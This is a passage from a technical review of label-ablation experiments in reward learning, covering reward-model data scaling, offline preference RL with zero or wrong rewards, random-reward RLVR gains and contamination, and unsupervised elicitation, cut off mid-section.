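The shape of a curve could depend heavily on the test. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on samples from four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. More data generally improved accuracy on new comparisons from the same dataset. For SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, the average gain was 2.4 to 4.7 percent per doubling, depending on the model. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The relevance of the labels seemed to matter more than their number, since 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

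Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of incorrect labels while keeping the number of labels fixed. When they flipped 30 percent of the labels at random, the reward models kept more than 90 percent of their peak accuracy in 13 of 16 cases. If the original labels had been perfect, the flips would have left only about 0.12 bits of information in each label. The noise also moved the predicted probabilities towards 50 percent, which accuracy does not measure because it depends only on which answer gets the higher score.

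A year later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger sweep in *WorldPM*. They turned votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, into 15 million comparisons. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these comparisons and tracked their progress on three groups of tests.

Adversarial tests pair a sound answer with one that contains a planted error, is incomplete or is off topic. Models of every size kept improving on these as the data grew. Objective tests, such as mathematics and coding problems, have a correct answer that a program can check. The largest model improved steadily on them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any. Subjective tests are scored against the preferences of people, or of an AI judge standing in for them. Results on these levelled off early or got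 worse for models of every size.

The WorldPM team suggests that this happened because the tests reward style, rather than because people's preferences are simple and the models learned them quickly. As the training data grew, the models' predictions depended less on length and formatting, while many subjective tests favour long, heavily formatted answers. The held-out Stack Exchange votes support part of this account. Where voters had preferred the longer answer, the model was 82 percent accurate almost from the start and stayed near that level. Where they had preferred the shorter one, it began at 57 percent and kept improving. A test in which the longer answer nearly always won would therefore have shown a flat curve even though the model was still learning.

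Style is only part of the explanation. After the researchers adjusted for it, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but extra data still did not help. They leave open why it didn't, but suspect that the votes and the tests conflict in other ways too.

The team also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, then scored the chosen answers on two public benchmarks that use AI judges. With the largest reward model, results peaked after 600,000 comparisons on Alpaca Eval but kept improving until about 10 million on Arena Hard, a roughly 17-fold difference. The Arena Hard judge is instructed to look for concise answers, whereas Alpaca Eval scores closely track answer length unless they are adjusted for it.

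Wang and colleagues next trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, either with or without the Stack Exchange training first. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models on the reasoning part of RewardBench:

| Preference pairs | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 88.0 | 96.4 |
| 100,000 | 92.4 | 95.4 |
| 800,000 | 95.9 | 96.8 |

A larger dataset seems to help a great deal without the forum votes, but the curve is nearly flat with them, even though the test and the datasets are the same. The starting model had already learned much of what it could learn from the preference pairs, using millions of human votes that the left-hand column does not count, so the flat curve does not mean that reasoning about answers became a simpler objective. The three datasets also come from different sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect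 of size. The votes made less difference on most other tests. On Arena Hard, going from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs raised the score by 6.5 points without the votes and by 4.4 points with them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives another example of a test on which a better model scores only slightly higher. The team's earlier reward model was based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model but trained on far fewer pairs. The new version raised the RewardBench score from 93.1 to 96.4. It raised the score on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model can look past style, from 64.7 to 92.8. Across the open reward models the team compared, gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably carry over to other tests.

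A record score can also be mistaken for the point where more data stops helping. About 290,000 pairs, or 1.8 percent of an early version of the Skywork data, were enough to beat the best previous open reward model, which was nearly nine times larger. Scores kept rising as the team added more curated data, so the other 98 percent were not necessarily useless.

### When a label is not a fixed unit

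The horizontal axis of these graphs counts labels, so a quick glance and a careful fact-check count equally. In one experiment, *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares three ways for people to check preference pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt would need, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well.

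*ResponseRank* (2025) learns more from each pair by estimating how strongly people preferred the winner. On MultiPref, a human-labelled dataset, it measured that strength by how much annotators agreed. The method matched the final RewardBench score of ordinary training with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair, and MultiPref has four annotations for each, so fewer pairs do not necessarily mean fewer human judgements.

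A model can also be given information alongside the labels. Liu and colleagues trained one model to write grading criteria and a second to judge answers using those criteria. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The researchers attribute the plateau to the criteria, which made the judge's task much simpler. If they are right, the curve shows how many examples a judge needs once it has the criteria, but little about how much input it takes to specify good answers in the first place.

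### What the count alone can establish

A sweep over the number of labels can show that a certain number is enough to reach a given score. By the counting argument, this limits how much the labels could have contributed, but not how much the starting model contributed.

A curve that rises reliably is more informative than a flat one, because it shows that the labels contained information the system had not yet learned and that the test could detect at least part of it. But it does not show that the objective is complex, since careless labelling can make even a simple rule slow to learn.

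When models trained on two different numbers of labels score the same, the label counts alone can't show why. A baseline score without any informative labels helps. Ziegler and colleagues had one for their style tasks, and the starting model lost so clearly that pretraining alone can't explain the results. But their labelers' votes still fit three explanations: the idea of happy text is simple, the idea is complicated but GPT-2 had mostly learned it in pretraining, or the 5,000-label and 20,000-label models really differed in ways the voters missed. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change something besides the number of labels.

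## Experiments that remove the reward from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out for itself. Each recorded step contains a situation, an action, the situation that followed and a reward, and the algorithm looks for a policy that would collect a high total reward. In the preference-based version, a reward model fitted to comparisons of recorded clips supplies the reward for every step. An experimenter can easily replace all these rewards with zeros and train again, as a control in which the reward carries no information.

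### Datasets that hardly need a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this control on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used public collection. They wanted to find datasets on which a good score would be evidence of a well-learned reward. They trained policies on the true reward, on zero at every step, and on the dataset's average reward at every step. These are some of the scores for one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression:

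| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot), medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah (running robot), mixed skill | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On four of the five hopper datasets, the constant reward did better than the true one. Shin and colleagues kept a dataset for their later experiments only if the true reward beat all three alternatives by a margin of about 20 percent of the range of scores. Five of the 17 datasets passed: the two mazes, the traffic task, a kitchen robot task and a half-cheetah dataset recorded from random actions.

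The algorithm's formula shows why a reward can be unnecessary. Advantage-weighted regression trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, and gives each action the weight

exp((R − V(s)) / β)

Here R is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, V(s) is the average total that follows situation s, and β is a constant. Actions that turned out better than usual get more weight. If every reward is zero, R and V(s) are both zero and every weight is 1, so the algorithm copies the recordings. Copying is enough if an expert made them. Other offline algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded actions and can give similar results. On expert half-cheetah recordings, the BEAR algorithm scored 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with the constant reward.

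Copying does not work in the mazes, where the recordings show a ball travelling to one random destination after another. A copy of this behaviour keeps wandering, and without the reward the algorithm has no way to identify the right destination. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend recordings of random behaviour or of many different tasks.

Whether a dataset passes also depends on the algorithm. On the mixed-skill half-cheetah recordings, another algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), scored 5,603 with the true reward and only 1,145 with the constant one. On the medium maze, BEAR scored 19 with the true reward and 30 with the constant one, both worse than acting at random. BEAR failed to learn the maze task even with the true reward, so replacing that reward made no useful difference.

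### Tasks that no recording shows

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that copying could not solve. In one, the recordings show a robot moving between random points in an open maze, and none contains a complete lap. One of the researchers compared clips, favouring counter-clockwise movement. The resulting policy joined pieces of different recordings to circle the maze indefinitely. All six participants in a user study taught the same behaviour.

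Another task used 1,000 recordings of a randomly moving cart with a pole attached. The researchers trained one policy to swing the pole clockwise and another to swing it counter-clockwise. The recordings show each behaviour for about 72 of every 200 steps, while the trained policies managed 128 steps clockwise and 190 counter-clockwise. Both policies learned from the same recordings, so the opposite directions must come from the comparisons, and a constant reward could not have produced both behaviours.

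### How a wrong reward can produce good behaviour

Copying does not explain every success without a reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents for *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which compared the true reward with zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. On the medium-skill hopper recordings, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level, a policy that copied the data scored 53. An algorithm called ATAC scored 85 with the true reward, 94 with zero rewards and 92 with the reversed reward, so even agents trained on wrong rewards did much better than the behaviour they learned from.

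Part of their explanation is that a hopper recording ends when the robot falls. A robot that stays up longer also travels further, so a recording's score in this dataset is almost proportional to its length.

The other half of the explanation is pessimism. An offline algorithm cannot test what happens outside the recorded situations, so designers make it assign a low value to any action that leads there. The recordings stop at a fall, so falling counts as leaving the data. The algorithm therefore favours behaviour that can continue within the recorded situations for a long time, even if the rewards are all zero. For the hopper, this is hopping without falling over. A policy that only copies does not take later steps into account, so it may copy an action that leads to a fall a few steps later.

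Pessimism can even outweigh a reward that penalises staying upright. Suppose every step earns −1, and each later step counts for 1 percent less than the one before. Staying within the data forever is worth −100. If the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to leaving the data, staying within it is the better choice. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct.

They also prove a theorem about when a policy trained on a wrong reward will be nearly as good as the best policy under the true reward, and will rarely leave the data. The conditions are roughly as follows:

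- The recordings cover everything the best policy would do.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough. Its policy must do nearly as well as any policy that stays within the data, even under rewards that match the given one on the data and are very low elsewhere.
- The wrong reward is bounded, and a policy cannot collect much more of it by straying very slightly outside the data.
- The data have a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within them and nearly maximises the wrong reward also does well under the true one.

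The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the positive bias. Requiring this bias is close to assuming that staying within the data is the same as succeeding at the task. The bias is present in recordings of an optimal policy and in some datasets where longer recordings are better, but Li and colleagues' method of estimating it uses scores under the true reward. The theorem also doesn't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that survives.

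Training without the true reward clearly failed on some data that lack this bias. The half-cheetah task never ends early, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps. On a mixture of medium and expert recordings, ATAC scored 92 with the true reward but only 46 with zero rewards, while copying scored 68. The reward also mattered more when the data were varied. On hopper recordings from many stages of training, ATAC scored 102 with the true reward, 66 with zero rewards and 48 with the reversed reward, because it could stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor.

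Two details of the set-up make the successes slightly less impressive. For most algorithms, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and each kind of reward, and chose the best by its true score. That choice conveys very little information, but someone without the true reward could not have made it. Before training on wrong rewards, they also deleted the moment of each fall from the hopper recordings, since otherwise falls would have counted as part of the data. On recordings of a hopper acting at random, ATAC scored 6 with the true reward before the deletion, 19 with the true reward after it, and 23 with zero rewards after it, so most of the wrong reward's apparent advantage here seems to have come from the deletion.

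### Label-ablation curves on these datasets

Suppose a team fits reward models to 10, 100 and 1,000 comparisons of medium-skill hopper clips, then trains policies with ATAC. A reward model that ranked every clip backwards could still lead to a score of about 90, so the curve would probably be flat whatever the comparisons contained. The recordings already held the information about how to hop, because someone had chosen which policy to record and when to stop. The team would therefore be wrong to conclude from a flat curve that ten comparisons are enough to teach hopping.

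This is leakage. The policy can hop, so the score is a valid measure of the policy. But it is almost useless for evaluating the reward model, because good and bad reward models lead to similar scores.

Shin and colleagues' results show how misleading a high score can be. They rescaled scores so that random actions get 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. With a computer supplying the comparisons, their best method for choosing clips scored 94 on both the medium-skill hopper recordings and the small maze. On the same scale, training on the constant reward would score 104 on the hopper and 13 on the maze, so only the maze result is evidence that the policy learned anything from the comparisons.

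### What later benchmarks changed

For this reason, Choi, Jung and colleagues made new recordings of two suites of simulated tasks, Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the Meta-World recordings, reports that policies cannot learn these tasks from random or constant rewards.

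Choi and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with their own method, LiRE, which sorts clips into ranked lists so that each answer yields several comparisons. LiRE also uses a different formula to link scores to choices. A computer supplied the answers, and the table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Ordinary, 500 labels | Ordinary, 1,000 labels | LiRE, 500 labels | LiRE, 1,000 labels | True reward |
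|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 98 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Press a button from above | 10 | 9 | 67 | 83 | 88 |
| Close a box | 10 | 17 | 52 | 89 | 93 |

The ordinary reward model's curve is flat for both the drawer and the button. The drawer curve is near the ceiling, and uninformative rewards fail on these recordings, so the flat curve is fairly good evidence that 500 labels are enough. The button curve is flat because the method makes poor use of its labels. LiRE did far better with the same number and kept improving with more.

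Meta-World recordings can have the same problem. Wrong rewards often worked on the ones Li and colleagues made themselves. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward and 92 percent with the reversed one. Li and colleagues had marked success as an ending in which the robot could remain forever, while failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. They note that without this marking, all the recordings would be equally long and would generally have no positive bias.

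Practice since then has been mixed. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) still uses D4RL robot datasets, with 100 to 500 labelled pairs, but it also reports how closely the learned rewards correlate with the true ones, which is a useful direct test of the reward model. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, along with Adroit manipulation tasks, which D4RL also includes.

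Yang and colleagues' method uses recordings that don't reveal the task to reduce the need for labels. It first learns from unlabelled recordings how actions affect later situations, and prepares policies for many possible rewards. It then uses the comparisons to choose a direction in a space of a few hundred dimensions, though further training on them improves the result. It therefore needs few labels partly because it has already learned about the environment.

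*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) has perhaps the simplest remedy, which is to report the true-reward and zero-reward scores for every task. If the two scores are close, the task cannot show much about the labels. The paper warns that expert recordings can make the reward irrelevant, while purely random ones can make it hard to train any policy.

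### Curiosity in place of a score

Agents that explore for themselves can also do well without a reward for the task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents without access to the game score, rewarding them only for reaching situations they had predicted badly. These agents scored well on many Atari games. Progress in a game often leads to new scenes, while losing sends the player back to a familiar start, so seeking novelty can raise the score. A curiosity-only agent is therefore a useful baseline for judging how much human comparisons contributed when an agent trained on a few hundred of them plays such a game well.

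## Experiments that train language models on random or wrong rewards

In 2025, researchers training language models on mathematics gave rewards at random instead of for correct answers. One popular model improved almost as much as it did with correct rewards. Several teams have since offered explanations, and which one is right affects how to interpret any result in which a model seems to learn from very few labels.

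### Rewards from an answer key

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers a question and a program compares the final answer with an answer key. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so training needs no reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the lack of human annotation as one of the method's attractions.

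An answer in the key still counts as a label if a person supplied it. The model is not given the key. It receives only a signal of whether each of its answers matches, which carries at most one bit per attempt, but it can attempt the same question many times.

### How GRPO uses the rewards

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

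A = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A constant reward therefore has no effect in GRPO, so a control whose rewards carry no information has to use random ones.

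GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and it uses clipping to stop the model from changing too much in the process. Let q be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, training tries to increase

min(qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any q outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit, and ε is typically 0.2. A positive advantage therefore stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20 percent, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it has shrunk by 20 percent.

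### Gains from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the gains after 300 training steps.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
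| True | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| One example | Matching the key on a single training question | 26.0 |
| Wrong label | Matching a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

These figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote an earlier version, in which the gains were 24.6 points for wrong labels, 24.4 for one example and 16.4 for format. The abstract of the February 2026 revision and the version at the ICML conference that year give only the gains from random and true rewards, which are unchanged.

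Of these rewards, only the coin toss is a zero-information control. A majority vote reinforces the answers the starting model already gives most often, and a format reward teaches the model how to present an answer. Wrong labels can also be informative. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so they reward mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that the model can match a label only if it gives an answer the program can extract.

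Rewarding 70 percent, 30 percent or even 0.1 percent of answers at random eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, but performance did not change when no answers were rewarded.

Unlike Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models usually got no better, or got worse, when trained on random and wrong rewards. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model improved significantly only with true rewards. Gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from true ones. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

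### A low starting score

Part of the gain may come from how researchers measured the starting model. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model when that model has a better prompt, such as one with worked examples.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text that surrounds each question, greatly lowered the starting model's score. The apparent gains from reinforcement learning mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without the template. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did.

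The starting model could therefore already solve many of the problems it seemed to learn to solve. But this doesn't explain why random rewards would push it towards its better behaviour.

### Code, and the dispute over clipping

Before training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. The model wrote a program and then predicted the program's output. These answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code gradually rose to as much as 95.6 percent.

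Most of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. After 150 steps of training on random rewards, it solved 325 of the 500 problems, up from 247. On the 142 problems where it switched, the number it solved rose from 34 to 98. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after training, the number fell from 164 to 155.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether code caused the improvement. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6. Denying the reward to any answer that mentioned Python eliminated the gain from format rewards but did not reduce the MATH-500 gain from wrong labels, so code is only part of the explanation. The researchers suggest that training may also reinforce other useful habits, such as repeating less.

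A coin toss is as likely to reward an answer written in words as one that uses code, so something else must favour code. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally likely, and their effects on a token normally cancel out. The proposed mechanism is clipping, which upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20 percent, clipping removes the updates that would move it further in that direction and keeps those that would move it back.

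These corrections can push a token that starts at 50 percent probability up or down. A token that starts at 85 percent would have to reach 102 percent to trigger the downward correction, which is impossible, so on average clipping can only push it up. The same applies to any token that starts above about 83 percent. Clipping could therefore raise the probability of tokens the model was already very likely to write.

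Experiments disagree on whether random rewards need clipping to improve a model. When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping in three ways, random rewards produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping sometimes got worse. The model's answers became more uniform with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in either case.

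Chen and colleagues also argue that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. Clipping applied to at most 0.2 percent of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This comparison isn't decisive, because the ordinary signal averages to zero under random rewards, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up over hundreds of steps. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that it isn't necessary, but results varied so much between runs that a few of them could support either side.

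### Memorised test questions

Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 percent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 2 percent correctly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

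They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, with up to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and trained models on those with 5 and 10 steps. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards and wrong labels made training unstable and produced small gains at most, which faded as problems got longer. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

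Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the MATH-500 gains. They accept that clipping could produce these gains by strengthening high-probability text, in this case memorised answers.

The arithmetic experiment differs from MATH-500 in more ways than contamination. The correct answers often have many decimal places, so the model would almost never have matched them exactly. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for close answers, which makes the reward for correct answers more informative than the usual 0 or 1. The model may also have no good habits in long decimal arithmetic for training to strengthen. The results show that random rewards don't help on every test, but they don't show that memorisation is the only way such rewards can help.

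Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained on uninformative or wrong rewards. They focused on problems that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. When they restored part of layers 18 to 20 to its state before this training, accuracy on these problems fell from 98 to 86 percent on the MATH-500 test and from 88 to 72 percent on the MinervaMath test. On the LiveMathBench test, it stayed at 70 percent.

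Yan and colleagues treat the newly solved problems as leaked, which comes close to assuming what they set out to show. That group would also include any problem the model now solves because it switched to code. MinervaMath is also a surprising example of contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed fewer than 1 percent of the benchmark's problems when Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave it the first 60 percent of each one.

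Yan and colleagues roughly gauged the size of the effect with a more selective test. They trained a detector for signs of memory retrieval and weakened the relevant neurons only when it fired. The model then got 19 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems wrong and still solved the other 109. The detector never fired on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. Some of the gain therefore seems to depend on memory, and the true share could be higher than these results show because the neurons were weakened, not switched off.

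### Gains without contamination

Chen and colleagues think that whether random rewards help depends on the strength of the starting model. They tested a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping. Ordinary Llama models get worse under random rewards, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much.

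Their theory starts from the signal that random rewards destroy. If n of the G answers to a question are correct, true rewards would give the correct answers a combined advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n) / G

With coin tosses, the expected value is zero, so this whole amount is lost. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. A strong model therefore loses less from bad rewards, which would help explain why its training is more stable. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are correct, and a small loss doesn't explain why the score would rise.

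Contamination could also explain the distilled Llama result. Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama model it started from and the teacher model used for distillation show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The experiment does show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence against contamination as the only explanation in *Mirage or Method?*. They compared two models on mathematics and logic tasks. To measure what a model could already do, they checked how often at least one of several attempts at a problem was correct. The table shows some of their scores, in percent. Operation is part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, and SynLogic is a set of synthetic puzzles.

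| Model and test | Start | Random rewards | One selected example | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Random rewards helped both models on the Operation questions, even though neither model could complete any of those questions from part of its text. Both models could often solve the questions in several attempts. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that random rewards work when the starting model is already competent at the task, whether or not its training data included the test.

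The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic, where it was weak. On another part of KOR-Bench, where it was competent, it gained 13.6 points from random rewards but lost 4.4 points with wrong labels. Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Random, wrong and format rewards all raised Llama's score on Operation by 8.4 to 9.6 points, which suggests a common cause, such as learning to present answers properly.

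In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported that random rewards produced large gains on synthetic arithmetic for some versions of OLMo 2. This is also evidence against contamination as the only cause.

These results make it harder to use random rewards as a test for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained the base version of its open language model on random rewards and saw no gains, which it took as a sign that test items had been successfully removed from the training data. That is plausible, but a contaminated model might also fail to gain if it had no suitable habit to strengthen. The result is more useful as a zero-information control. Since random rewards did not improve Olmo 3, its gains under true rewards probably came from the information in those rewards.

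### Training on one labelled example

In one-example training, the model attempts the same question repeatedly, and the algorithm rewards the attempts that match the answer key. Shao and colleagues reported in June 2025 that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 points when training used the full answer key. A label-ablation curve would therefore look nearly flat between one label and thousands.

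One label cannot contain much information about mathematics. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME, the label conveys at most about 10 bits, however many times the model attempts the question. The starting model must already have contained nearly everything else needed for the higher score. The random-reward result supports this, since rewards assigned by coin toss raised the score by 21.4 points without any information from the answer key.

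In *Mirage or Method?*, training Qwen2.5-7B on one randomly chosen question with a correct label gave a MATH-500 score of 58.7 percent, barely above the 57.5 percent from random rewards on the full set of questions. Training on one example selected by an algorithm gave 65.2 percent. Measured from the starting score, the selected example produced 81 percent of the gain from the full answer key. Measured from the random-reward score, it produced 57 percent of the gain, and the randomly chosen example produced 9 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Operation, the selected example did no better than random rewards.

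On SynLogic, where training with the full set of labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5 to 42.6 percent, training on one example did not help. The puzzle may have been a poor choice, because the starting model failed every sampled attempt at it, and GRPO cannot learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. The researchers then tried two easier puzzles. The model learned to solve them and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. One label seems to be enough to bring out or improve a skill, but not to teach a varied set of new skills.

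### How much the labels contribute

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the cause of the gains from random rewards is still an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, because clipping or chance could strengthen a habit of writing code, recalling an answer or presenting it in the right format. The mix of causes may differ between models and tests.

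For Qwen2.5-7B, true rewards beat random ones by 13.5 points on MATH-500, 28.8 on Operation and 32.4 on SynLogic. Informative labels therefore helped even where random rewards worked well, and most of the gain on the unfamiliar puzzles depended on them. Much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 didn't depend on the labels, so a flat label-ablation curve there would not show that mathematics is a simple objective.

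The same caution applies to experiments with inaccurate labels. Suppose errors are random, and a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. According to the theory that Gupta and Joshi describe, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − a − b

When rewards are coin tosses, J is zero and the theory predicts no learning, but the Qwen results show that a model with a strong prior can improve anyway. Flipping the rewards on 40 percent of questions gives a J of only 0.2. In one experiment, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.85 to 72.02 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30 percent of rewards flipped. Some of Qwen's tolerance for wrong rewards probably comes from its prior, so a team that looked only at the Qwen result might overestimate how careless an answer key can be.

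Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, using problems newer than the model, and reporting results for random and format rewards as baselines. The ICML summary of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends such baselines.

Random rewards are an imperfect baseline because they can lower a model's score. On MATH-500, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 32.5 to 26.8 percent, while true rewards raised it to 38.6 percent. Subtracting the random-reward score would attribute 11.8 points to the labels, although the model finished only 6.1 points above its starting score. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting score is misleading, because a different prompt would have raised it by 19.4 points. A team needs both baselines, with the starting model tested under the best prompt available.

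## Experiments that use no labels

The left end of a label-ablation curve is a budget of zero labels. The random-reward experiments reached this point by making the rewards uninformative. In unsupervised elicitation, the model produces its own labels and trains on them. If it performs as well as a model trained on human labels, the human labels added nothing that the test could detect.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The method starts with unlabelled items, such as maths solutions that may be right or wrong, and looks for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model. The researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) using those labels.

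### How the method chooses labels

ICM scores a whole set of labels at once. For each item, the model reads all the other items with their current labels and assigns a probability to the label of the remaining one. The mutual-predictability score, M, adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

M = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other items and their labels)

Here xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. The score is high when the model can confidently predict each label from the rest, which tends to happen when all the labels follow one concept that the model has learned.

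Labels are also easy to predict if every one of them is "true". ICM discourages this with a logical-consistency penalty, I, which counts contradictions. Two solutions that reach different answers to the same problem cannot both be true, and A and B cannot each be better than the other. The full score is

U = αM − I

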